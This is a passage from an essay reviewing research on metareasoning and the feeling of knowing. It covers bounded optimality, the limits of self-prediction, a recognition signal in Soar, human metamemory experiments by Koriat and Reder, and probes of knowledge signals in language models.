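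They suggest predicting the planner's progress instead. Their methods use a planner that keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal, and estimate from those bounds how much another round of planning would improve the plan. In their experiments, these methods did best on problems where good metareasoning could help most. The rover gives up an exact answer about its own thinking and relies on a forecast from a few convenient numbers, much as an agent with process-state buffers would.

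### The regress of deciding how to decide

Metareasoning also takes time, so the rover has to decide how much of it to do. That decision takes time too, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022) illustrates this regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount at once, first choose a method for picking the amount, or first think about how to choose a method. Each level seems to improve on the last for the same reason, so it is unclear which decision she faces or whether any choice could be fully rational.

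*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) avoids the regress by asking which program is best for a given machine in a given kind of environment, rather than which action or sequence of computations is best for each decision. An agent that runs the best such program is bounded-optimal. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains why a best program always exists. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so some program must do at least as well as every other.

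A bounded-optimal agent follows a program with whatever amount of self-monitoring gives the best results over the agent's whole life, so it doesn't need to justify each decision about how long to think. That amount might be large, or as little as a single familiarity signal. The designers or a learning process, rather than the agent, must find the program. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably optimal programs for simple machines, using an automated mail sorter as an example, but a proof that a best program exists gives little practical help in finding one for a coding agent.

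Thorstad answers that an action, the deliberation behind it and the choice of how to deliberate should be evaluated separately, and each can be rational or irrational regardless of the others. He rejects the idea that an agent can stop the regress by settling for a good enough decision, since it would still need to decide what is good enough. He also rejects the idea that rational agents should do whatever is best in the limit of infinitely many levels, partly because real agents never face such a problem. Most face only the first few levels because they cannot act on considerations from higher ones. Even if an agent could deliberate at the twelfth level, the rational choice there might be to do nothing.

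A good monitor will therefore sometimes let mistakes through. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. In studies he cites, people took longer and felt less sure on such questions than on versions without the trap, so they seem to have some awareness of the risk. But a person who overrode every quick answer would spend far too much time on careful calculation, so it is rational to accept some errors.

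Thorstad also mentions an increasingly popular view that people manage their thinking largely by responding to feelings that arise as they think, without analysing their reasoning. If that is right, a feeling of knowing can end the regress in practice, even if it is inaccurate, because an agent can respond to it without further deliberation.

### How close cheap rules come in simulation

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, tested how much an agent loses by using a simple rule in place of optimal metareasoning. Their program scores each possible computation with a weighted sum of four quantities: the expected improvement if it were the last computation, the value of perfect information about everything, the value of perfect information about only what the computation concerns, and the penalty for running it. The program learns the weights by trial and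 error before it faces the task.

In one set of simulations, an agent chose between two and five options with unknown success rates and could first simulate any of them, with a penalty for each simulation. Optimal metareasoning scored an average of 0.660 after penalties, and the learned rule scored 0.654, or 99.1% as much. An agent that treated each computation as its last scored 0.60. One that always thought as much as possible scored only 0.20 because it lost so much to penalties. On small planning problems, the learned rule reached 98.4% of the optimum. Callaway and colleagues did not compute the optimum for larger ones because it would have taken significantly more than six hours.

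These results exclude the time the rule takes to run, so Callaway and colleagues also simulated an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty was 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. The manager could run slow weather simulations for one city at a time. Choosing the next city took the program between 1 and 3 milliseconds. They counted this as 3.6 seconds to be safe, which reduced the number of simulations by at most one, and the program still made better decisions than a manager who divided the simulations evenly among the cities.

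Metareasoning that takes little computation can therefore work very well when the agent knows what its computations do. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their program has an exact model of its computations, including how each result should change its beliefs. A coding agent has no such model of its memory searches or attempted repairs. The simulations show that an agent can use self-knowledge with little computation, but the simulated agents started with much of that knowledge.

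### What full access would leave unknown

An agent that could instantly read everything it had stored would still not know everything it could do, because reading stored information does not reveal everything that follows from it. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, but nobody can find that move just by reading them. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd. The definition of pi determines the answer, but someone who knows the definition can reasonably put the chance at 50%. Similarly, the agent that has never connected its login and database libraries could read everything it had stored about both and still not know whether it could connect them.

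There is also no general method for predicting an agent's answers. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose someone wrote a predictor that could take the complete description of any agent and correctly predict whether it will answer yes or no to a question. Someone could then build an agent that runs the predictor on its own description and gives the opposite answer. The predictor would be wrong about that agent, so no predictor can be right about every agent, even with a complete description of each one.

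*Undecidability everywhere?* points out that an agent predicting itself completely would also have to predict its own predicting, and then its predicting of that.

Restricting the question to a fixed amount of time makes it answerable in principle, but the answer may come too late. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's argument that any general method for predicting whether a decision-maker will reach a decision within a time T, and what the decision will be, must sometimes take longer than T. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) makes a related point about single programs. If a program already computes its result in the fastest possible way, nobody can get the result sooner.

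An outsider is in a slightly better position. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson notes that one agent can predict another with only slightly more computing power, since a program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. Someone with a copy of the coding agent and a somewhat faster computer could therefore find out what it will do before it does it. But they would have to run the computation for the whole job just to decide whether to assign it to the agent.

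### How far these limits apply to ordinary tasks

The impossibility proofs apply to methods that must correctly predict every possible agent, including one built to do the opposite of what is predicted. A patch's test results don't normally depend on what anyone predicted. Coding agents also work within limits, such as the 70 tool calls that Barkan and colleagues allowed, so they always stop. In principle, one can find out what an agent will do on a given repair by letting it try.

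The engineer also needs a predictor that is calibrated and discriminating, not one that is certain. Such a predictor can still be wrong about many individual cases. If an agent has solved nine of ten very similar tasks, 90% is a sensible forecast for the next one. The proofs do not rule out forecasts like this, which require no inspection or simulation.

The cost of simulation matters more, but how much depends on the stakes. Suppose a trial run on a copy of the system costs $2 and detects every bad patch, and a bad patch on the real system costs $200. If 28% of patches fail, the $2 trial run saves an average of $56, so it is worth doing even though it takes as much work as the repair. An agent fixing a spelling mistake in a comment should skip the trial run. A realistic trial run also requires a copy of the database, the tests and the other programs involved, none of which the agent could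 obtain by inspecting its memory.

Prediction becomes hard in practice when a task is long or unlike anything the agent has done before. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each must succeed, and failures are independent. An agent that succeeds at 99% of such steps will complete the task about 61% of the time, while one that succeeds at 98% will complete it about 36% of the time. The agent would need an extremely precise estimate of its reliability on single steps to tell these cases apart. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sketches a proof that in chaotic environments, where small errors grow, an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will remain accurate.

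Full access would therefore help an agent most in identifying tasks it can't do. If a repair requires the name of a certain setting, and the agent could see that it had never stored the name and had no way to look it up or work it out, it could confidently decline the job. Finding the name would be much weaker evidence that it could do the repair, because it might still fail for other reasons, so inspection alone could rarely establish that it would succeed.

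### When a cheap signal is worth checking

Some of this loss is recoverable if a signal can reveal gaps without a full search. Suppose that a search of memory costs S and a perfectly accurate signal of whether memory holds anything relevant costs R. Let q be the probability that it holds nothing relevant. An agent that always searches pays S. An agent that checks the signal first always pays R, and pays S only when there is something to find, so its expected cost is R + (1 − q)S. Checking first is cheaper when:

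R + (1 − q)S < S, which simplifies to R < qS

For example, if a search takes 10 units of resources and memory has nothing relevant 30% of the time, the signal is worth checking if that takes fewer than 3 units. If checking takes 1 unit, the agent uses an average of 8 units instead of 10. If memory almost always has something relevant, the agent should just search. The rule assumes that successful and unsuccessful searches take the same amount of resources.

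Real signals make mistakes. Let f be the share of empty cases in which the signal wrongly indicates that there is something to find, and let m be the share of the other cases in which it wrongly indicates that there is nothing. If missing an available answer costs the agent L, the condition becomes:

R < q(1 − f)S − (1 − q)m(L − S)

False alarms make the signal less useful, but at worst they lead the agent to run searches it would have run anyway. Misses can be much more harmful. In the example, a signal that gives a false alarm in 40% of empty cases is still worth up to 1.8. A signal that gives no false alarms but misses 5% of the available answers, each worth 50, is worth up to 1.6. With a miss rate of 11%, it would be worse than no signal, even if using it took no resources.

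### A recognition signal in Soar

Li, Derbinsky and Laird (2012), in *Functional Interactions between Memory and Recognition Judgments*, built a signal of this kind into Soar to indicate whether the agent has come across something before. The signal takes little computation because it reuses the indexes Soar already keeps for storing and finding memories. One version checks semantic memory and ignores context, while another checks episodic memory and takes context into account.

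The two versions can be informative together. Li and colleagues give the example of someone on a bus who recognises a face and, after some thought, realises that it belongs to the butcher from the market. An agent in this position would recognise the face semantically but not episodically, because it has never seen the face on a bus. It could then conclude that it knows the face from somewhere else.

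They tested the signal on working out which meaning a word has in a sentence. "Ran", for instance, means different things in "he ran the race" and "he ran the code". The agent began with no knowledge of word meanings and worked through 91,046 words. For each one, it could search episodic memory for the same word in the same grammatical position. If that found nothing, it could search semantic memory for the word in any position. It answered with whatever meaning it found, or with "don't know". It then learned the correct meaning and stored it in both memories.

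| | Always searching | Searching only after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic searches | 91,046 | 29,073 |
| Semantic searches | 61,972 | 44,776 |
| Words answered correctly | 44.7% | 44.7% |

The signal eliminated 68% of the episodic searches and about half of all searches without changing accuracy, because all the searches it prevented would have failed. Every search it recommended found something.

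An earlier version of the agents was less reliable, with a false-positive rate as high as 38.6%. The episodic signal used a word's grammatical position as context, but Soar included in that position a link that was the same in every sentence, so the signal found matches where there was no useful memory. Li and colleagues fixed this by representing the agent's situation differently. They warn that other errors are possible because the semantic signal checks features one at a time. An agent that has stored a red car and a blue bicycle would recognise both "red" and "bicycle", and could wrongly expect to find a red bicycle.

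Showing the signal to the agent slowed Soar much more than calculating it did. Without the signal, Soar took an average of 0.436 milliseconds per decision. When Soar calculated the signal but did not show it to the agent, the average was 0.458 milliseconds, an increase of 5%. When Soar also placed the signal in working memory, the average rose to 1.09 milliseconds, two and a half times the original, mostly because the agent's rules had to match against many more items.

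Li and colleagues do not report how long a search took, so their results do not show that the agent saved time overall. The R < qS rule can give the search time above which the signal would save time. The signal prevented 79,169 searches, or 0.87 per word. If the agent made one decision per word and both kinds of search took equally long, the threshold would be about 0.025 milliseconds for the hidden signal and about 0.75 milliseconds for the signal in working memory. Both thresholds rise in proportion to the number of decisions per word.

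This matters for the 2025 proposal because process-state buffers put their signals in working memory. An architecture could use a hidden signal to skip pointless searches with almost no extra computation, but the agent could not reason about that signal or report it. Some of the extra computation that self-knowledge requires comes from putting the signal in working memory, although a better representation might reduce it.

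Even in its final version, the signal predicted only whether the agent would find an answer, and many of the answers were wrong. If the agent had learned "ran" from the sentence about the race, it would recognise the word in the sentence about the code and retrieve the wrong meaning. Li and colleagues count this as a correct prediction because the search found something. With the signal, the agent's 73,849 successful searches gave it an answer for 81% of the words. It got 44.7% of all the words right, so by our calculation about 55% of its answers were correct.

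Full inspection would not have solved this problem either. Li and colleagues calculate that an agent would have scored 70.9% if it had always chosen the right meaning when it had seen that meaning before. For roughly a quarter of the words, then, the agent had already stored the right meaning but gave a different one. Even if it could have seen every meaning of "ran" in its memory, it would still have had to understand the sentence well enough to choose between them.

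Suppose the agent had used recognition as its measure of confidence, claiming to know the meaning of every word it recognised and of no others. If each "don't know" counts as a failure, its AUROC for correct answers over all 91,046 words would have been about 0.67. This is better than guessing, but only because recognition identifies the words for which the agent had no answer. The agent would have had the same confidence in every answer it gave, so the AUROC among answered words would have been exactly 0.5. If it had claimed to be certain of those answers, it would have been overconfident by 45 percentage points.

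## Human experiments on the feeling of knowing

The recognition signal in Soar predicted whether a memory search would find anything. People make similar predictions about themselves. A woman who cannot think of an actor's name may be certain that she knows it and that she would pick it out of a list. This is called a feeling of knowing, and it can also come before a person tries to answer. *The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling* (2020) groups it with feelings about what the mind can do, rather than feelings about what it has already done.

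People are the best-studied agents that must judge what they know without being able to list the contents of their memory. By controlling what people learn, experimenters can also find out where these judgments come from.

### Hart's monitor

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart introduced a method that many later studies adopted. Koriat, in *Metamemory*, illustrates it with the question "What Biblical character allegedly lived 969 years?" A participant tries to recall the answer. If she fails, she judges whether she would recognise it among alternatives. She then takes a multiple-choice test on the same question, which shows whether her judgment was right. In most such studies, the judgments predict recognition better than chance, but far from perfectly.

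Hart's explanation was that an internal monitor directly detects whether an item is in memory, even when the person cannot retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. A person with such a monitor would have a limited form of the access that Laird and colleagues deny their agents, because she could find out that she had stored something even when she couldn't retrieve it.

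The theory explains why feelings of knowing are accurate, and it fits the tip-of-the-tongue experience, in which people seem to sense the missing word. A monitor would also save people from searching for things they never learned. People do search longer when the feeling is strong, but they would do this whatever produced the feeling, as long as they trusted it.

### Koriat's accessibility account

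Koriat proposed that people have no such monitor and infer what they know from the search for it. Someone trying to remember a name may think of its first letter, a similar name, or the occasion when she heard it. The more of these clues come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger her feeling of knowing. She cannot directly check whether the clues are correct, so wrong clues strengthen the feeling too.

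Earlier experiments could not test this properly because experimenters usually asked for the judgment only after a wrong answer. For example, if the question was which principality lies between France and Spain, a participant who said "Andorra" would go on to the next question, while one who said "Liechtenstein" would have to judge whether she knew the answer. Being asked might itself reveal to her that she was wrong. In a 1973 experiment by M. Blake, participants memorised three letters and later had to report three, guessing if necessary. Positive feelings of knowing rose from 32% when none of the letters was correct to 73% when two were. But because participants had to guess, nobody could tell how many letters had really come to mind.

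In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students each memorised 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. Each string appeared for one second. The students then named colours for 18 seconds as a distraction, and reported as many of the letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason not to guess. Finally, whether or not their letters were right, they estimated their chance of recognising the string and tried to pick it out of eight.

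The second experiment used 24 students, strings of five consonants, delays of 15 or 25 seconds, and ten options in the recognition test. Koriat also timed how long the students took to start their reports.

| Letters reported | First experiment: estimated chance | First experiment: recognised | Second experiment: estimated chance | Second experiment: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% | 6% | 21% |
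| 1 | 21% | 53% | 14% | 32% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% | 26% | 38% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% | 43% | 57% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | | | 50% | 90% |

With a few exceptions, both the estimates and the success rates rose with the number of letters. Overconfidence was not a problem, and in the second experiment the students were underconfident by about 17 points.

About 89% of the reported letters were correct in each experiment. To test whether the wrong letters mattered, Koriat compared reports with the same number of correct letters. In the first experiment, more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons and with worse recognition in 15 of 19. Two students, on one trial each, mistakenly reported the entire previous string. All four letters were wrong, yet their average estimate was 90%. If the feeling came from a monitor that detected the right string in memory,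 wrong letters should not have strengthened it. In the second experiment, wrong letters again strengthened the feeling but had no clear effect on recognition.

The feeling of knowing was weakly related to accuracy. Students in the first experiment who reported four letters gave an average estimate of 89% if all four were correct and 82% if some were wrong. Koriat attributes this difference to speed. In the second experiment, students began fully correct reports sooner than partly wrong ones. Among reports with the same number of letters, they gave higher estimates after quick reports (43%) than after slow ones (39%).

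Koriat also tested whether the students knew anything about their memories that an outsider could not have worked out from the letters they reported. In the first experiment, the students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.34 with recognition, and the number of letters they reported had one of 0.33. In the second, the correlations were 0.21 for the estimates and 0.31 for the number of letters. Anyone who saw the letters a student reported could therefore have predicted recognition about as well as the student did, so the estimates were not introspection by the standard of Song and colleagues.

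Before she reports anything, however, a person has evidence that others lack. In a 1990 study by Nelson and Narens, observers watched a participant's face and noted how long she spent on each question. Their predictions of whether she would recognize the correct answers were better than chance but worse than her own. Koriat attributed her advantage to clues in her mind that the observers could not see. She had privileged access to the products of her search, which did not require privileged access to the memory she was searching.

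The third experiment shows that the feeling of knowing can be nearly worthless. Another 24 students learned Hebrew translations for 48 invented "Somali" words. Half the translations had good connotations and half had bad ones. When students could not recall a translation, they could say whether its connotations were good or bad, or abstain. They then estimated their chance of recognising it among six words.

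| Response | Estimated chance | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about good or bad | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong about good or bad | 47% | 54% |
| Abstained | 35% | 60% |

Having any impression of the word, right or wrong, raised the students' confidence by at least 12 points but did not help them recognise the word. They recognised 61% of the words to which they had given their higher estimates and 57% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results support Koriat's account of what produces the feeling of knowing, but they could not test his account of why the feeling is accurate, because it was not accurate in this experiment.

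### Why the feeling is usually right

A judgment that does not depend on whether the clues are true can still be accurate if most of the clues are true. Koriat argues that they usually are, because a stored memory is more likely to produce correct fragments than incorrect ones, and people usually recall nothing when they have not stored the answer.

Suppose someone follows the simplest rule and feels that she knows the answer whenever one comes to mind. She faces 100 ordinary questions and 100 deceptive ones, and an answer comes to mind for 60 in each set. When none does, she guesses among the four options in the recognition test and is right a quarter of the time.

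| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer comes to mind | 60, of which she gets 54 right | 60, of which she gets 6 right |
| Nothing comes to mind | 40, of which she gets 10 right | 40, of which she gets 10 right |
| AUROC of the feeling | 0.84 | 0.37 |

She monitors herself the same way in both cases. This helps her tell what she knows from what she doesn't on the ordinary questions, but on the deceptive ones she would do better to believe the opposite of what she feels.

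Real questions can have this effect. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes an experiment in which Israeli participants had to name the US state that contains Yale University. None of them gave the right answer, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right state at 45%, but only 8% succeeded. Another group, asked to locate the College of William and Mary, offered no answers and correctly felt that they didn't know. Yale was familiar enough to make people think of possible states, which raised their confidence even though the right state wasn't among them.

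People with better memory also tend to be better at judging what they know. Koriat divided the students in his first experiment by how many strings they recognised. He used gamma, a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well their judgments distinguished the strings they would recognise from those they would not. Gamma averaged 0.67 in the better group and 0.40 in the weaker group. Students in the better group recalled more correct letters for the strings they went on to recognise, so the amount that came to mind was a better guide for them. If the same is true of artificial agents, those with weaker memory will have less reliable warnings about their abilities, even though they need them more.

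Mixing easy and hard questions can inflate these scores, as it can with collections of software tasks. Koriat points out that an experimenter can raise the correlation by adding hopeless questions, such as one asking for the maiden name of Columbus's grandmother.

People rely on their confidence even when it is a poor predictor of whether they are right. In a 1996 experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, which Koriat summarises, students won one shekel for each correct answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and could skip questions. Their willingness to answer followed their confidence almost perfectly, with gamma correlations of 0.93 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for recall. This made them money on ordinary questions. They relied on confidence just as heavily on questions where it had little validity, and would have lost a good deal of money if the experimenters had made them pay.

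### Familiar questions with unknown answers

Lynne Reder and other psychologists proposed a different cue, the familiarity of the question. On this account, the feeling arises before a person searches their memory and helps them decide whether to search. In a 1987 study, Reder had participants rate how common some words were, then used some of those words in general-knowledge questions. Seeing the words beforehand made participants more likely to feel they knew the answers, without making them more likely to know them.

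Reder and Ritter tested the feeling of knowing with arithmetic problems in 1992. Schunn, Reder and colleagues describe the procedure in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997). Participants saw a problem with two two-digit numbers and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. The limit was meant to be too short for them to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they chose to retrieve it, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. The same problems came up repeatedly, so participants gradually learned some of the answers. Their quick choices were usually right.

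Reder and Ritter then switched the operator in some of the practised problems, for example by asking for the sum of two numbers that participants had only multiplied. Participants had never seen the answers to these new problems, but they chose to retrieve them just as often as the answers to the practised ones.

This result has another possible explanation. A participant who has often multiplied 23 by 14 might begin to recall the product when she sees 23 + 14, and mistake this for knowing the sum. Her feeling of knowing would then come from partly recalling an answer, though the wrong one. To rule this out, an experimenter has to make a question familiar without letting participants learn any answer to it.

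Schunn and colleagues did this with 25 participants but analysed the results of only 20, because one did not finish and four hardly ever chose to retrieve. Half the problems were multiplications and half used an invented operator, "sharp" (#), which adds the tens digits, adds the units digits, and multiplies the two sums and 3 together. For both operators, participants gave only the last two digits of the result. For example, 52 # 34 is 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, so the answer is 44.

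A quarter of the 252 trials used special problems that participants answered only two of every seven times they appeared. The other five times, participants chose between retrieving and calculating, and the screen then went blank before they could give or see an answer. The order was random, so they could not tell in advance which problems they would have to answer.

| What happened | Points |
|---|---|
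| Chose to retrieve, correct and on time | 50 |
| Chose to calculate, correct and on time | 5 |
| Correct, but missed one of the two time limits | 1 |
| The screen went blank after the choice | 2 |
| Wrong, or missed both time limits | 0 |

A thousand points were worth a dollar. Someone sure of calculating correctly would expect 5 points from calculating, and more from retrieval whenever her chance of success was above 10%. Choosing to retrieve therefore made sense even for someone who thought she probably couldn't recall the answer. But participants were more cautious than the payoffs required and chose to retrieve on little more than a third of trials.

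Participants made their choices in less than 650 milliseconds on average, and the choices discriminated well, with a gamma of 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for sharp. But their confidence grew on the special problems even though they knew the answer on only about 10% of these trials, compared with 26% for ordinary problems. When Schunn and colleagues controlled for how long participants had spent looking at each problem, participants were as likely to choose retrieval for a special problem as for an ordinary one. Seeing a problem more often made them more likely to choose retrieval but did not by itself make their answers faster, which suggests that the feeling of knowing followed exposure to the question.

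A second experiment tested whether this lasts. Schunn and colleagues analysed data from 25 of the 29 participants, who practised 16 problems over 300 trials and returned the next day to learn new ones. The new problems included some from each day with the operator switched. Participants knew the answers to about 3% of the same-day switched problems, compared with 36% of the problems practised on the second day, but they chose retrieval equally often for both.

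The evidence for an effect after 24 hours is weaker. Across all 25 participants, how often they had seen a problem the day before made no significant difference. The difference was marginal when Schunn and colleagues excluded seven people who chose retrieval almost never or very often. A more sensitive analysis did find an effect. When the operator changed, people chose retrieval for the same problems for which they had chosen it on the first day. How often they had actually retrieved the answer did not improve the prediction of these choices.

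Ten of the 25 said afterwards that they had noticed the switched problems. They chose to retrieve the previous day's problems slightly more often than the others did (30% against 28%), so noticing the switch apparently did not keep them from being misled by it.

### The source-of-activation-confusion model

Schunn and colleagues explain these results with a network in which every number, operator, problem and answer has its own node. For instance, the nodes for 23, 14 and the multiplication sign link to the node for 23 × 14, which links to the answer. Each node has a resting strength, which works much like activation in ACT-R.

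When a problem appears, its numbers and operator become active and pass activation along their links. A node has a limited amount to pass on, which it divides among its links in proportion to their strength. The model then takes A, the activation of the most active problem node, and calculates:

P(choose to retrieve) = N[(A − T)/σ]

N is the area under a normal curve to the left of the value in brackets, T is the person's threshold, and σ is the amount of random variation. The formula does not include the activation of the answer's node. A problem's node gets stronger every time the problem appears, with or without an answer, so the special problems come to feel as familiar as the others.

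The operator has little influence because it appears in so many problems. In the first experiment, each number appeared in two problems and each operator in eight. Schunn and colleagues give each number and operator a starting activation of 50 and set σ at 45. Suppose also that all links are equally strong, every problem node has a resting strength of 40, and the person's threshold is 100. A number then passes an activation of 25 to each of its problems, while an operator passes only 6.25.

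| Problem shown | From the numbers | From the operator | Total activation | Chance of choosing to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised problem | 50 | 6.25 | 96.25 | 47% |
| Same numbers, other operator | 50 | 0 | 90 | 41% |
| Practised numbers never seen together | 25 | 6.25 | 71.25 | 26% |

Switching the operator barely changes the feeling of knowing, even though it makes the answer wrong, while separating the numbers changes the feeling a good deal. The model is named for this kind of mistake, in which a person detects activation but misjudges its source.

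The model also explains why people would consult a feeling of knowing instead of just trying to retrieve the answer. The problem's node becomes active as the person reads the question, so the signal is available before the search and takes almost no extra effort. R would therefore be close to zero in the R < qS rule for deciding when a signal is worth checking.

The model accounted for 85% of the variation in individual participants' choices in Reder and Ritter's data. Some of that fit came from giving each participant a separate threshold. When Schunn and colleagues shuffled the model's predictions within each participant, so that only the thresholds could contribute to the fit, the shuffled predictions still accounted for 54%. A rival model, in which people chose retrieval more often as the session went on, reached 71% but could not explain the effect of familiarity. With the same settings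 except those specific to each person, the original model accounted for 69% of the variation in the first of the new experiments, and 49% for the special problems alone.

### Combining the two accounts

Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that familiarity and accessibility contribute to the feeling of knowing at different times. The familiarity of the question produces a quick first feeling. If this feeling is strong enough, the person searches her memory, and whatever comes to mind raises her confidence further. Otherwise she gives up. The amount that comes to mind should therefore matter mainly for familiar questions.

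They tested this with groups of four questions. In one group, participants were asked who composed the music for *Swan Lake*, who choreographed it, and the same two questions about a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Mentioning *Swan Lake* makes a question more familiar. Asking for a composer brings more candidate answers to mind, because people can name more composers than choreographers. If people reasoned carefully about their chances, having more candidates might make them less confident.

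Forty students tried to answer such questions and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Both cues raised their estimates, which averaged 49% for familiar questions and 33% for unfamiliar ones, and 45% for questions with many candidates and 38% for those with few. As predicted, the number of candidates made a clear difference for familiar questions but only a small one for unfamiliar questions.

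Hardly any of this confidence reflected knowledge. The students recognised about 29% of the answers to familiar questions and 27% of the answers to unfamiliar ones, when guessing would give 25%. Familiarity therefore added 16 percentage points to their estimates but only about 2 to their success. Koriat and Levy-Sadot had chosen obscure questions and tried to match them for difficulty, so the experiment shows how familiarity affects confidence when familiarity is not a sign of knowledge, but not how often it misleads people in ordinary life.

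The evidence on timing is less convincing. In a second experiment, 60 students bet on whether they would later choose the right answer from two, half at once and half after ten seconds. The number of candidates should have mattered only after the delay, but it also affected the immediate bets. How the cues combined did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two conditions. Koriat and Levy-Sadot then pressed another 20 students to answer even faster, in 1.7 seconds on average, and the number of candidates still had an effect. They suggest that reading a question automatically calls up some associations before any deliberate search begins. This is plausible, but it makes the two stages harder to tell apart. Schwartz and Smith had also found a different pattern in a 1997 study of tip-of-the-tongue states, in which the amount of available information mattered only when the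 cue was unfamiliar.

Later researchers have largely kept both cues. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review, still attributes the feeling of knowing to partial recollection, familiarity or both. It is less clear whether correct fragments affect the feeling more than incorrect ones. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that earlier studies disagreed. They asked 26 people to report the feeling before listing any fragments, so that the listing could not influence it. People with more accurate fragments were more likely to recognise the answer, and the feeling predicted recognition on only some trials.

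People can also reason about what they know. Most would have no immediate feeling about how old Dwight Eisenhower was when he died, but they could still estimate their chance of picking the right age from a list. *Metacognitive Feelings* (2024) separates these deliberate judgments from feelings, which arise automatically. People who reason about their knowledge can discount a misleading cue if they know where it came from, as the Wordle player could if it remembered reading recipes for offal. But Koriat observes that people often don't know what caused a feeling of knowing, even though they are fully aware of the feeling and act on it.

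### How far the human results carry over

These experiments show that an agent can judge its memory better than chance without inspecting it. They also show that its errors can be predictable. An experimenter who knows which cues a person relies on can produce false confidence by repeating a question without its answer or by choosing a question that brings wrong answers to mind.

The cues work for people because someone who has seen a question many times has usually seen its answer too. Schunn and colleagues had to blank the screen to break that link. A system that learned differently might lack that connection. In a language model's training text, for example, a topic can come up constantly while a particular fact about it is rare. The topic's familiarity would then be a poor guide to whether the model knows the fact.

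Failing to recall anything also gives people evidence about what they know. Koriat's students could leave out letters and had a reason to, so the number they reported reflected the strength of the memory. Blake's participants always had to give three letters, so the number couldn't indicate how strong their memory was. A language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any question, so, much as in Blake's experiment, the fact that it answers reveals little about whether it knows the answer. Its internal activity may still differ between answers it knows and answers it makes up, but the human experiments can't show whether it does.

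The experiments also tested memory for letters, words, facts and sums, whereas the engineer wants to know whether an agent can complete a repair. Koriat mentions Janet Metcalfe's studies of insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly instead of building up from fragments. What comes to mind beforehand may therefore be a poor guide to whether the person will succeed. How much an agent can recall about the code may be an equally poor guide to whether it can complete a repair that depends on an idea it has not yet had.

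## Studies of model internals: signals of knowing in language models

Koriat could only infer what came to his students' minds from the letters they reported. Researchers who study a language model can record every activation as it answers a question, alter some of them, and see how the answer changes. This lets them look for a feeling of knowing inside the model and compare it with what the model reports.

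### How well the memory design fits a language model

A language model's weights correspond to the closed long-term memory in the design by Laird and colleagues. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find no established evidence that deployed models can access their own weights, which are far too numerous to fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Even if each weight took only one token (a word or part of a word), a model with seven billion weights and a window of a million tokens could read only about one seven-thousandth of its weights at a time. It also couldn't tell from those numbers what it knows about a subject such as Portugal.

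The context works well as a working memory, since the model can refer back to anything in it. It is less clear that the activations do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in Claude models, the part of the activations a model can readily report and reason with makes up less than a tenth of its internal activity and holds only a few dozen concepts at a time. Most of the remaining activity resembles the processing inside an ACT-R module, which the agent's reasoning has no access to.

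Token probabilities resemble metadata. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose one. Only the chosen token enters the context. If the model answers "Lisbon", the context is the same whether the probability was 99% or 40%, much as ACT-R's numbers stay behind Laird's "wall". But ACT-R keeps a number for each stored item, while a language model computes token probabilities only when someone asks a question, and they apply to words rather than facts. A model that could equally well begin with "Lisbon" or "The capital is Lisbon" may give each opening a modest probability without any doubt about the city.

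The comparison fails for two of ACT-R's other metadata, recency of use and utility, because training a language model leaves no record of either. Each example slightly changes many weights, and other examples change them again, so no entry records when the model learned a fact or how often using it helped.

A model's weights retain traces of when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so that the model couldn't draw on what it had learned about these people in earlier training. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people who were not in the probe's training data.

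Training the model on an old set again moved that set to the "most recent" end of the scale, and training longer on a set moved it further in the same direction. ACT-R's activation also rises with recency and repetition, so the model had something similar. The two are not exactly the same, because after 30 further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, when every set was equally recent, a probe could still distinguish the first set from the last with 63% accuracy.

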